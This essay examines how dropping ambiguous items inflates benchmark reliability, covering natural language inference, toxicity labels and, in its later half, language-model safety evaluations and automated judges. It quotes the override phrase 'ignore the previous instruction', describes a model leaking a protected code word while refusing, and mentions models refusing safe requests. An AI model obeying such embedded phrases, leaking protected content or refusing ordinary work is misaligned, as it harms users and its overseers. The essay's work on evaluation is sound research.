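Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built the ChaosNLI dataset, described in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, by collecting 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. They chose only pairs on which the original five votes had split three to two, about 15% of each development set (the data researchers use to check models before the final test).

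With 100 votes per pair, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. In one of these pairs, a woman wearing headphones sits on a bench, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators said that this follows, but 93 of the next 100 chose neutral, since headphones can be silent. The pair was mislabeled but hardly ambiguous, and a test-set builder who dropped every three-to-two vote would have discarded it along with the parachute example.

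Nie and colleagues then sorted the pairs by how much the 100 people agreed, and tested the leading models of the time. Accuracy was about 90% where agreement was highest and about 50% where it was lowest. RoBERTa-large, the most accurate of these models, matched the original label on 75% of the SNLI pairs with three-to-two votes. If it got 95% of the other pairs right, leaving out the three-to-two pairs would raise its score by 0.15 × (95 − 75) = 3 points, from 92% to 95%.

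Newer models do little better on the same pairs. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open models that reason at length before they answer. The table gives accuracy against the majority of the 100 votes.

| | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common label | 54% | 46% |
| RoBERTa-large (2020) | 79% | 64% |
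| Seven reasoning models (2026) | 75–78% | 61–69% |
| Majority vote of another 100 people | 94% | 86% |

The comparison slightly favours RoBERTa-large, which was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The seven newer models are of moderate size, so the strongest current systems may do better. On the MultiNLI pairs, reasoning lowered the accuracy of five of the seven.

The last row suggests that a model could do better on disputed pairs. Nie and colleagues describe predictions on the most disputed ones as little more than guesses at the majority's opinion, but a second crowd of 100 usually chose the same majority label as the first, so most of these labels don't depend on who happened to vote. A single person would match the majority label less often than a crowd does, and some of the models' errors are the kind that any individual reader would make.

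The link between human disagreement and machine errors also appears outside inference. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with people who had classified texts for research. For each text, the researchers held out one human label and checked whether two other people agreed. In the studies with more reliable labels, the models matched the held-out label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when they didn't. A test set containing only the texts on which the pair agreed would hide that 23-point difference.

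### Ambiguous sentences kept on purpose

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a test set that deliberately includes the cases others remove. It has 1,645 sentence pairs, 35% of which have more than one correct label. The researchers wrote or selected 142 of the pairs. A language model generated the rest, which linguistics students labelled and the researchers checked. Each ambiguous pair comes with a rewritten sentence for each possible meaning.

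"I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news. When nine people judged whether it contradicts the claim that the cat was not hit, seven chose neutral and two chose contradiction. When the researchers replaced "I'm afraid" with "I'm worried", all nine chose neutral, and when they used "I'm sorry to share", all nine chose contradiction. Across the ambiguous pairs, agreement rose from a kappa of 0.12, barely above chance, to 0.67 after these rewrites.

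These rewrites target the exact point on which readers differ, which a paragraph about boating may not settle, so this result need not conflict with the finding that more context did not help. Many of the annotators' disagreements in AmbiEnt therefore came from the sentence itself, and the same person could often see both meanings. People accepted the true readings as possible 97% of the time, but they also accepted 47% of the decoys, perhaps because many decoys were close paraphrases of the original.

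Liu and colleagues asked language models to write the alternative readings. Human judges accepted GPT-4's answers for 32% of pairs, compared with 90% for the readings in the collection. In a simpler true-or-false test on what a sentence could mean, GPT-4 scored 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Both results date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models. They also don't show how much reliability is overestimated on ordinary text, because the collection's builders deliberately looked for ambiguity, so 35% is not its natural frequency.

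More recent systems can predict some disagreements. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a contest in which 15 teams predicted how annotators had divided on paraphrases, irony, sarcasm and inference. One part used a soft metric, like those for chest X-rays. In another, teams predicted each annotator's own choice. On the inference test pairs, the best system had an error rate of 12% for individual choices, compared with 34% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. On irony, the best system's error rate was 29%, compared with 32% for the baseline.

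The inference result probably overstates how well the systems would perform in ordinary use. The best ones used the annotators' written explanations for their labels, which would not normally be available, and every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning mainly helps a model settle on one answer. When models were given each other's reasoning, they nearly always reached the same conclusion, but how they divided the remaining probability among the other answers still depended mostly on the model.

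### Scoring a toxicity classifier against individuals

Websites use classifiers to find toxic comments, but people differ widely about which comments are toxic. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studied 1.8 million comments collected by Jigsaw, a Google unit, each rated by four to ten people. Developers normally turn these ratings into one majority label per comment, and the best published classifier had an AUC of 0.95 on such labels. Gordon and colleagues wanted to know how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions.

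Scoring the classifier against every individual rating would unfairly penalize it when people misread comments or click the wrong button. Gordon and colleagues therefore estimate each person's *primary label*, the answer that person would give most often if asked many times without remembering earlier answers.

They could measure inconsistency because the data include about 100,000 repeat ratings of a comment by the same person. Let *p* be the chance that someone departs from their primary label. Two answers from that person differ if exactly one of them departs from it, so the rate of self-disagreement is

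*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

Few people rated the same comment often enough to make an estimate for each person, so the researchers pooled comments on which annotators were similarly divided. For comments on which 55 to 60% of people chose the same label, *r* was 0.291, which gives a *p* of about 0.176.

Now suppose that six out of ten people call a comment toxic. Some of the six departed from a primary label of "not toxic", and some of the four departed in the other direction. If *t* is the true share of people whose primary label is "toxic", the observed share should be *t*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *t*)*p*. Solving for *t* gives

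*t* = (observed share − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*) = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) = 0.65

The correction moves the split from 60–40 to 65–35. A classifier that labels this comment toxic gets 65% credit, rather than the full credit it would get under a majority label.

The next table adds two comments with invented values of *p*, and scores a classifier that always gives the majority's answer.

| Comment | "Toxic" votes | *p* | Primary label "toxic" | Credit for the majority's answer |
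|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 6 of 10 | 0.176 | 65% | 65% |
| C | 1 of 10 | 0.05 | 6% | 94% |

The classifier scores 100% against the majority labels, 87% against the primary labels and 83% against the raw votes.

### Checking the fall from 0.95 to 0.73

Gordon and colleagues summarise their result as a fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.73, but the two figures come from different classifiers. The best published model scored 0.95 on majority labels. A hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer would score 1 on those labels, but 0.73 against individual annotators' labels. The researchers also trained a real model with a popular design. Its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726, so the drop for a single classifier is about 0.25.

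The size of the drop depends on how well the method removes inconsistency. The imaginary classifier's AUC is 0.70 without any correction and 0.81 with a second way of estimating *p*, which looks for patterns in how groups of annotators vote. Gordon and colleagues checked the main method on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, which showed their usual answers. The correction moved the AUC only about 36% of the way from the score based on raw votes to the score based on usual answers. If the same were true of the whole collection, the correct AUC would be nearer 0.80 than 0.73. This is a rough extrapolation from unusual comments, but it agrees with the second estimate.

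The researchers call these scores the highest that any classifier could reach, but a higher AUC is possible because their imaginary classifier only answers yes or no. A system that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would have a higher AUC, because it would place one that 40% find toxic above one that nobody does.

AUC also makes the disagreement look more widespread than it is. The published figures imply that the majority's answer would match roughly nine out of ten individual opinions, since most comments are plainly harmless. The disagreement is concentrated among the "toxic" opinions, about half of which concern comments that the majority did not find toxic. A classifier that follows the majority would leave those comments up.

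Other contested tasks show similar limits. A classifier that always followed the majority would agree with 80% of individual opinions on whether web pages contain adult content and 63% on whether climate articles are credible, although the second figure comes from only 50 articles. It would agree with 99.7% on the right sense of an ambiguous word, a task with little room for opinion.

### Hidden votes and deleted comments

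The toxicity test includes every comment, so the exclusion rate is zero and the formula for the overestimate gives zero. However, the majority label leaves out opinions that differ from it, and the formula still works if one counts opinions as the cases. For comment B, the label drops 35% of the primary opinions. A classifier that gives the majority's answer matches all the kept opinions and none of the dropped ones, so the overestimate on that comment is 0.35 × (100 − 0), or 35 points.

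Deleting comment B has a different effect. The score against majority labels stays at 100%, so that score alone wouldn't reveal the deletion. The score against primary labels rises from 87% to 97%, because more people would have objected to the decision on comment B than to any other. Publishing the individual votes would restore the information lost by using majority labels, but not the information lost by deleting a comment, because its votes are deleted too.

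Gordon and colleagues object to deleting contested items. They cite studies in which removing such items or giving them less weight improved test accuracy for hate speech and sentiment, but point out that the same kinds of comment will still turn up when the classifier is in use.

### Noise or information

Liu and colleagues say that benchmark builders systematically exclude ambiguous items, and cite a 2009 article on annotator agreement by Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman. Builders have a reasonable motive, since a model can gain a point on such items without understanding anything better. Even Nie and colleagues, who collected 100 votes per pair to preserve disagreement, doubt whether comparing models by their accuracy on the most disputed pairs is useful.

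Many other researchers want to keep the disagreement. Leonardelli and colleagues list among them Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who wrote "Truth is a lie" (2015), and Barbara Plank, who wrote about "human label variation" in 2022. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) found that fewer than 80% of new annotators supported the official label on many SNLI pairs, and proposed training models on the full distribution of annotators' labels. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that minimising disagreement and "fixing" data sets is a gross oversimplification, because disagreement can come from the annotator, the text or the context.

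Part of the dispute is about whether a task has rules. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount that in 2005 some linguists wanted a stricter definition of inference, while others replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people. A rule can turn an ambiguous case into a clear one. If annotators must assume that both sentences describe the same event, the two sentences about boats contradict each other and anyone who says "neutral" is wrong. SNLI has a similar rule, which ties both sentences to one photograph.

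Rules help less with toxicity. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech hardly improved their agreement, and another in which experienced Reddit moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Even if a company had a perfectly clear policy, a classifier that applied it correctly could still annoy a third of the company's users, who did not write the policy. The company would need separate scores for how well the classifier follows the policy and how many users accept the result.

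The case for filtering out disputed items is strongest when the score is used only to rank models on a skill such as grammar or logic, and weak when someone will read the score as a forecast of how a model will perform. But keeping these items does not require treating every stray vote as a considered opinion.

### Telling carelessness from a real difference of view

Careless labels are common enough to matter. The SNLI paper reports that workers guessed at random in an early batch, and that afterwards only about 30 trusted people cast the extra votes. Nie and colleagues made about one in ten pairs a hidden check with a known, almost unanimous answer, and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on these checks. The remaining workers scored about 92%, so even attentive people miss some clear cases.

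The votes are one sign that the disagreement doesn't come from random clicking. Random clicks would spread across all three labels, but none of the 100 judges of the parachute pair chose contradiction. Their votes split evenly between entailment and neutral, and a careful reader could defend either.

Polling a second group of people is another way to check whether the disagreement is more than random clicking. When Nie and colleagues collected a second set of 100 votes on some of the pairs, the new split was very close to the old one, with an average distance of 0.06 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' predicted splits were at least 0.22 away. Random clicking at a steady rate would also produce similar splits in both groups, so this check works only together with the hidden questions.

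Language models can serve as extra annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the 13 models disagreed with each other much more on texts that had divided human annotators. Careless human labeling of clear texts would not make the models disagree. But models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that a dissenting person was wrong.

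Asking annotators the same question again, as in the toxicity study, can identify slips and changes of mind, but not a person who misunderstands the task in the same way every time, because their consistent answers look like a firm opinion. Asking for reasons can help with this. In VariErr, a collection of 500 MultiNLI pairs, four annotators gave labels with explanations and later judged whether each label and explanation made sense. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes how this marks each label as an error or as genuine variation. The method is slow, requiring more than 7,700 judgments for the 500 pairs.

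Many projects remove annotators who disagree too often with the rest, which risks excluding people who sincerely hold a minority view. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski dropped 14 of their 509 raters this way, so they may have slightly understated the disagreement. Publishing the result with and without the removed annotators shows how much removing them changes it. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team excluded one annotator without considering the measures under study, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

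*Auto-Features* (2026), which covers car advertisements, compared 44 annotator accounts with a language model and with each other. The rule the researchers had set in advance flagged nobody. They then removed two accounts that agreed poorly with the model, and read all 30 affected records to check. Both annotators had routinely linked unrelated items, in one case matching the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. Replacing their labels did not change the agreement among the human annotators.

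## Ambiguous cases in safety evaluations of language models

People who disagree about whether a comment is toxic are also likely to disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is dangerous. In a typical safety evaluation, researchers send a language model hundreds or thousands of requests, many of which it should refuse, and grade each reply. A request may be ambiguous because a student and a criminal can ask the same question. A reply may be ambiguous if, for example, the model declines but reveals part of the answer. Two graders can also judge the same reply differently.

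The grader is often another language model, called an *automated judge*, because human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore have to test the judge as well, and they can leave ambiguous cases out of that test too.

### Requests with an innocent and a harmful reading

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) collects requests whose right answer depends on how one reads them. Someone who asks how a policy would classify a request may want either an explanation of the policy or the forbidden material itself. A document that a model is summarising may contain the words "ignore the previous instruction", which are part of the text and not an order to the model.

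A test of only plainly harmful requests leaves out ambiguous cases, so a model can do well on it by refusing everything that sounds dangerous. Reynolds cites work by Röttger and colleagues on models that refuse safe requests because the wording resembles that of unsafe ones.

The right reply to an ambiguous request can be hard to determine. In one of Reynolds's 18 test items, the user gives two instructions and then refers to "the previous instruction" without making clear which one. The answer key required the model to point out the ambiguity. Three small open models all answered without doing so, two following one instruction and the third following the other. Reynolds had marked all three replies as failures but came to suspect that the answer key was wrong. He left it unchanged because correcting a key after seeing the answers lets the results shape the test.

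That item belongs to a pair, and a model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right. Dropping the doubtful pair raises the models' pass rate from 50% (12 of 24 pairs) to 57% (12 of 21). That would be fair if the item were simply faulty, but real users write unclear instructions, and a model that guesses what they mean will sometimes guess wrong. The request therefore belongs in the test, even if its answer key needs work.

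The best reply to an unclear request is often a question. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant asked about a drug interaction. One hospital passes the question straight to the model and shows the first reply. Another has set up the same model to ask first about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. A test that sends only the original question to the model cannot distinguish the two systems.

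Filtering prompts can remove the need for such questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two coders rate eleven well-known tests from 0 to 2 on whether they measure how a model handles unclear requests. Chatbot Arena, where the public can enter any prompt, got a 1. Arena-Hard, which uses filtered prompts from Chatbot Arena, got a 0.

### Replies that are neither harmful nor a refusal

Widely used safety test sets mostly keep ambiguous replies and give them a middle score. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) examined how well this works for 26 small language models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They ran every model on four safety test sets, which produced 715,312 graded replies. Each reply scored 0 if it was harmful, 0.5 if ambiguous and 1 if safe.

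| Test set | Requests | What counts as ambiguous | Average share of ambiguous replies | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | The model neither complies nor explicitly refuses | 55% | 10%, 92% |
| AirBench 2024 | 5,694 | The reply is partial or unclear | 35% | 7%, 81% |
| SALAD-Bench | 21,318 | The judge's estimate that the reply is unsafe falls in a middle range | 29% | 11%, 54% |
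| Simple Safety Tests | 100 | The reply is possibly but not decisively unsafe | 6% (16 models) | not given |

Shaik and colleagues write that ambiguous judgments dominate, which is true of HarmBench but not of the other sets on average. The SALAD-Bench figure also depends on the two cut-off points they chose for each model. That set's own judge labels each reply safe or unsafe, and the researchers used the cut-offs to create a middle category.

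The share of ambiguous replies matters because analysts can treat them in several defensible ways. The next table shows four models' HarmBench results under four treatments. Three of the models had been trained to follow instructions. The fourth, GPT-2 Small, dates from 2019 and had been trained only to continue text.

| Model | Harmful, ambiguous, safe | Ambiguous counted as safe | Counted as half safe | Counted as unsafe | Dropped |
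|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 1%, 26%, 73% | 99% | 86% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 13%, 10%, 77% | 87% | 82% | 77% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 22%, 18%, 59% | 78% | 69% | 59% | 73% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1%, 86%, 13% | 99% | 56% | 13% | 93% |

Dropping the ambiguous replies gives GPT-2 Small a score of 93%, ahead of Qwen and Llama, although that score comes from only about 55 of the 400 requests. GPT-2 Small ties for safest of the 26 models when ambiguous replies count as safe, but is among the worst five when they count as unsafe. Across 16 of the models, HarmBench rank varied by an average of 7.4 places depending on how ambiguous replies were counted, compared with less than one place on Simple Safety Tests.

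The right treatment depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone worried about a model giving dangerous instructions can mostly ignore gibberish, so for GPT-2 Small the relevant figure is the 1% of replies that were harmful. But gibberish should not count in a model's favour if the reader wants to know whether it recognises harmful requests. The middle score is most misleading when it mixes meaningless text with replies that partly help the user, and Shaik and colleagues cannot say how common each was because nobody reread the ambiguous replies.

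Some of their other results suggest that many of the ambiguous replies were just badly written. Ambiguous verdicts were more common when a reply was long, contained improbable wording, strayed from the request or jumped between topics, and less common for models trained to follow instructions. The researchers also trained programs to predict from such features whether a verdict would be ambiguous. On six models not used in training, their predictions were correct about 80% of the time on AirBench and 83% on HarmBench, compared with 50% for guessing. An analyst who drops ambiguous replies is therefore not dropping a random sample. The weakest models lose the most replies, so their scores are based on the few, unusual ones that remain.

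Shaik and colleagues propose publishing the share of ambiguous verdicts, which is plainly sensible. They also suggest an adjusted score:

adjusted score = average score × (1 − share of ambiguous verdicts)

This formula can rank a more harmful model above a less harmful one. GPT-2 Small gave a harmful reply to 1% of the HarmBench requests and has an adjusted score of 0.08, while Danube2-1.8B gave a harmful reply to 51% and has a score of 0.21. The formula gives a model a higher score when its replies are easy to grade, even if the grades are bad. Publishing the three shares separately avoids this problem and takes little more space.

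These results do not carry over directly to larger models. Shaik and colleagues found much less ambiguity in published AirBench results for models with at least 7 billion parameters. Even one of the small models, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, had only 10% ambiguity on HarmBench. Capable models write coherent replies, so any remaining ambiguity is more likely to be about content.

Reynolds gives an example of a coherent reply that is hard to classify. A model refused to reveal a protected code word but repeated the word while explaining its refusal. A grader who has to choose between "refused" and "complied" will be partly wrong either way, so Reynolds wants separate scores for whether the model did its task, whether it followed the policy and whether its reply created a risk.

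### Judges that miss partial success

A model judge can agree well with human graders overall while failing almost completely on the ambiguous class. Reynolds graded 54 replies by hand, 36 as full successes, 11 as partial successes and 7 as failures. He then had three language models each grade the same replies twice, once with the expected behaviour for each item and once without it.

| Judge | Expected behaviour shown | Agreement with Reynolds | Partial successes recognised |
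|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 Flash | yes | 67% | 0 of 11 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | no | 63% | 0 of 11 |
| Mistral 7B | yes | 65% | 2 of 11 |
| Mistral 7B | no | 67% | 1 of 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | yes | 78% | 0 of 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | no | 76% | 0 of 11 |

A judge that labeled every reply a full success would score 67%. Mistral Small was the only judge to score higher. In its best run, it used only two labels, never "partial", and classified nearly all of the clear cases correctly.

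If Reynolds had left the partial successes out of the comparison, the best judge would have agreed with him on 42 of the remaining 43 replies, or 98%. The judge disagreed with him on every partial success, and these made up 20% of all replies, so excluding them would have overstated its agreement by 20 points. A developer who saw the 98% might let the judge grade a large safety evaluation alone, and it would then record partial successes as full successes.

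The study is a small pilot. One person wrote the items and the answer key and graded the replies, and the judges were small open models, so little can be inferred from the figures about the best current judges. Reynolds also warns that 18 items are too few to measure the effect of showing the expected behaviour. But four of the six runs failed completely on the partial class, which is hard to attribute to chance.

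Larger models can have a similar weakness in other kinds of grading. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models can replace the people who check a grammar test for items with doubtful labels. The models agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95% of items but found only 9 to 20% of the problem items, while a single person found 47%. Only about one item in twenty was a problem, so a checker who approved everything would have agreed with the majority about as often as the models did.

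People also find the middle label hard to assign. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether a model holds its position or gives in when a user challenges it, with "partial capitulation" as the middle label. Most disagreements between people and the automated judge were between neighbouring labels. Two people graded the same 30 replies, and their agreement on the simpler question of whether the model gave in had a kappa of only about 0.40. The judge's kappa with each of them was between 0.41 and 0.47. The paper concludes that ambiguous labels cause most of the error, which is plausible. But with human agreement this low, the comparison can show only that the judge is about as consistent as the people, and 30 replies is a small sample.

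On HarmBench, Shaik and colleagues had two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade the same 6,400 replies. The judges gave identical verdicts on 75% of them. Keeping only the replies that neither judge called ambiguous would raise agreement to 89% but leave only 38% of the original set.

Most of the judges' 89% agreement is on replies that both called safe. At least one judge called 497 of the kept replies harmful, but both did so for only 234 of those. Of the 6,400 replies, Llama called 997 harmful and GPT-4o called 432 harmful. A safety team therefore can't take the 89% figure as evidence that the judges identify the same harmful replies.

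Clearer instructions may not bring judges into agreement. Reynolds cites a study by Alloula and colleagues in which judges mostly kept to their own standard of safety even when given a different one. Changing the definition of safety should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only 5% on average. They followed the new definition more than twice as well when the researchers presented the task as neutral classification.

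### Ties between two answers

Developers also use automated judges to decide which of two replies is better, and the best-known evidence for trusting them comes from such comparisons. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Each judge could prefer either answer or declare a tie. According to the abstract, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

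That figure leaves out the ties. The results for the first question in each conversation are:

| | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Two random judges | 50% | 33% |

Leaving out the ties removed 484 of 1,343 votes, or 36%. The other figures imply that GPT-4 and the human voter agreed on only about 32% of the removed votes, compared with 85% of the rest. The formula for the overestimate gives 0.36 × (85 − 32), or 19 points.

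This kind of exclusion depends on the judge's own verdict, unlike the removal of blurred photographs. When the person sees a clear winner and GPT-4 declares a tie, the rule deletes the disagreement. The researchers showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its preference changed, so the rule also deletes cases in which GPT-4 contradicted itself. In a separate test with very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time.

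The lower random baseline explains part of the drop from 85% to 66%, since random judgments match less often with three options than with two. But GPT-4 also does worse relative to chance, with agreement falling from 70% of the way between chance and perfect agreement when ties are excluded to about half of the way when they are included.

The claim that GPT-4 does about as well as a second person still holds, because leaving out ties inflates both figures by about the same amount. But on votes from Chatbot Arena, where the public compares two anonymous chatbots, leaving out ties hides most of GPT-4's advantage over the other automated judges.

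| Judge | Agreement with people, ties left out | Ties included | Share of votes left after removing ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 54% | 51% |
| Claude | 84% | 53% | 48% |

GPT-4's lead is 3 to 4 points in the first column and 10 to 11 in the second. The weaker judges gave contradictory or tied verdicts more often, and the rule did not count those verdicts against them.

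Leaving out ties is reasonable when the aim is only to rank chatbots. If two answers are equally good, the judge's choice between them hardly matters, because such choices tend to cancel out over many questions. Zheng and colleagues found that win rates based on GPT-4's verdicts closely matched those based on people's verdicts. This argument is much weaker for safety, which they say their paper largely neglects. A tie can mean that both replies are harmless or that both are dangerous, and the safety of each reply matters regardless of how it compares with the other.

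GPT-4's agreement with people also depends on how much the two chatbots differ in quality. Even with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the chatbots were close in quality and almost 100% when one was much better. A test of AI judges that uses only chatbots of very different quality will therefore make the judges look nearly perfect.

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found that a newer judge, GPT-4.1, called only 4.25% of single-question comparisons a tie, a category that included cases where both answers were poor. With so few ties, it picked the same winner as the human voter 2,298 times but the opposite one 1,102 times, so they agreed in 68% of the cases where both named a winner. A method that checks answers for particular facts matched the human's choice less often (1,862 times) but reversed it only 817 times, for 70% agreement. Which method looks better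 therefore depends on whether only matches or only reversals are counted.

Analysts can also inflate agreement by keeping ties and counting them as agreement with any verdict. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) compared verdicts from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Agreement ranged from 30.5% to 76.5% when a tie matched only another tie, and from 86.5% to 99% when a tie matched any verdict. The paper describes the second result as high agreement after allowing for uncertainty. But under that rule, a judge that called every comparison a tie would have 100% agreement with any other judge.

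### When several ratings are defensible

Ties are visible in the data, but when graders have to answer yes or no, the data don't show which graders thought both answers were reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking. In a *forced choice*, the grader picks one answer. For a *response set*, the grader marks every answer that could reasonably apply, which may be "yes", "no" or both.

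Suppose that 40% of graders call a reply toxic when they have to choose and 60% call it not toxic. Suppose also that 30% of those who chose "not toxic" would have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer too. The share of graders who consider "toxic" reasonable is then

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.58

If a company blocks any reply that at least half of graders could reasonably call toxic, it should block this one. But only 40% of graders call the reply toxic when forced to choose, so a company relying on forced choices would let it through. Nobody can work out the correct percentage from those choices without knowing the 30%.

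The same gap affects the choice of a judge. Language models and people may rate the same answers as reasonable but tend to choose different ones when they have to pick one. A judge that chooses among reasonable answers as people do will then score well on forced choices, even if another judge is better at identifying which answers people find acceptable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested this with eight commercial language models on 11 grading tasks, including toxicity, the factual accuracy of summaries and natural language inference. They asked each model for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. Then they selected the best judge by each of several agreement measures and checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how many had a certain property.

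The judges differed widely in how they resolved doubt. For the fluency of summaries, the figure corresponding to the 30% in the example ranged from 10% to 53%. As a result, the usual measures sometimes led to the choice of a poor judge. On fluency, one such measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. On one inference task, the usual measure led to the right choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the paper, covers nine models and reports that judges chosen with the usual approach can perform up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

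The experiment's main weakness is that its human response sets are simulated. The existing data contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers used the language models' behavior to choose a range of values for how often people would also have accepted the other answer. If people rarely see both answers as reasonable, the loss is small. One measure that compares the whole split of votes did almost as well as the new method until the assumed rate of accepting both answers reached 20 to 30%.

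Their remedies keep the ambiguous items in the test. The simplest is to add a "maybe" option with a clear rule for when to use it. Where forced-choice answers already existed, collecting both forced-choice and response-set answers for about 100 items was enough to recover most of the benefit. Response sets are more work for graders, who have to consider every option, and they don't work for scores on a continuous scale.

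Choosing only items on which several judges agree is not a safe alternative, because judges can share a mistake. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade writing by 32 models. The judges gave more than 9 points out of 10 to one business plan for a private tutoring company in China, although China had banned such companies in 2021. A filter based on agreement would have kept this item as a clear-cut success.

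The three judges ranked the 32 models almost identically (correlation 0.99), but the correlation was only 0.72 on individual pieces of writing. Agreement also tended to be lower for the better models. Song and colleagues conclude that judges rely on surface features such as fluency and formatting. Part of their evidence is that agreement fell when each judge first wrote its own grading guide based on knowledge of the subject. The drop could also have happened because the judges were then using different guides. Giving them the same headings restored much of the agreement. Either way, a judge reliable enough to rank models may still be unreliable for deciding whether a particular reply is safe to show.

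### The case for clear-cut requests

Safety researchers have good reasons to use plainly harmful requests. If a model explains how to do something that everyone agrees is dangerous, nobody can blame the wording of the question. Simple Safety Tests is a set of 100 short requests designed as a quick check for such failures. A failure is informative even if the requests are unlike those in ordinary use, because a model that fails the easiest cases is unlikely to be safe on harder ones.

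Clear requests also produce more stable results. Only 6% of GPT-4o's verdicts on Simple Safety Tests were ambiguous, and the way those verdicts were treated hardly affected model rankings. Judges graded these requests more consistently by some measures but not others. GPT-4o and Llama gave identical verdicts on 81% of the replies, compared with 75% on HarmBench. But they also gave opposite verdicts more often, with one judge calling the reply harmful and the other calling it safe on 11% of replies, compared with 4% on HarmBench. With ambiguous verdicts set aside, agreement was about the same on both sets (88% on Simple Safety Tests and 89% on HarmBench). Agreement on harmful replies, which matters most, was higher for the clear requests. Of the replies that at least one judge called harmful, both did so for 78%, compared with 47% on HarmBench.

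A perfect score is less informative than a failure. A model that refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test could still fail on up to about 3% of similar requests, since a model with a 3% failure rate would pass 100 in a row about 5% of the time. At a 3% failure rate, a product that receives a million such requests would fail on about 30,000 of them.

Clear-cut tests also cannot show how a model handles borderline requests. Suppose one model refuses a request if at least 30% of reviewers would refuse it, and another only if at least 70% would. Both refuse every request that all reviewers would refuse and answer every request that no reviewer would refuse, so both get perfect scores on clear-cut sets of harmful and harmless requests. But if at least 30% and fewer than 70% of reviewers would refuse a request, the first model refuses it and the second answers it. A company choosing between the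 models would probably care a great deal about those requests.

Doing well on one safety test set may not predict a good result on another with the same purpose. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them about safety. Safety tests meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models differently. BBQ, a test of social bias that deliberately includes questions without enough information to answer them, ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. Such weak correlations make it risky to treat one score as a measure of safety in general, though they don't prove that any of the tests is bad, since test builders may mean different things by "bias" or "refusal".

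None of these studies measured the overestimate against deployed traffic. To do that, researchers would have to score the same model on a clear-cut set and on a random sample of its users' requests, including ambiguous ones. They would also have to decide what counts as a good reply to an ambiguous request.

For a model that handles 99% of clear requests well, overestimating reliability by less than one percentage point could mean almost twice as many failures as a test of clear requests suggested. A test could also underestimate reliability. Sets of harmful requests contain a far higher proportion of attacks than most products receive, so a model may fail less often in ordinary use than in the test.

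The user requests needed for such a study already exist. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe WildBench, a test whose builders started with more than a million logged conversations between real users and chatbots. Researchers could draw a random sample from logs like these, have several people judge each request and reply, and report results separately for requests on which the judges agreed and those on which they disagreed.

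## Removing faulty questions and coding tasks from language-model benchmarks

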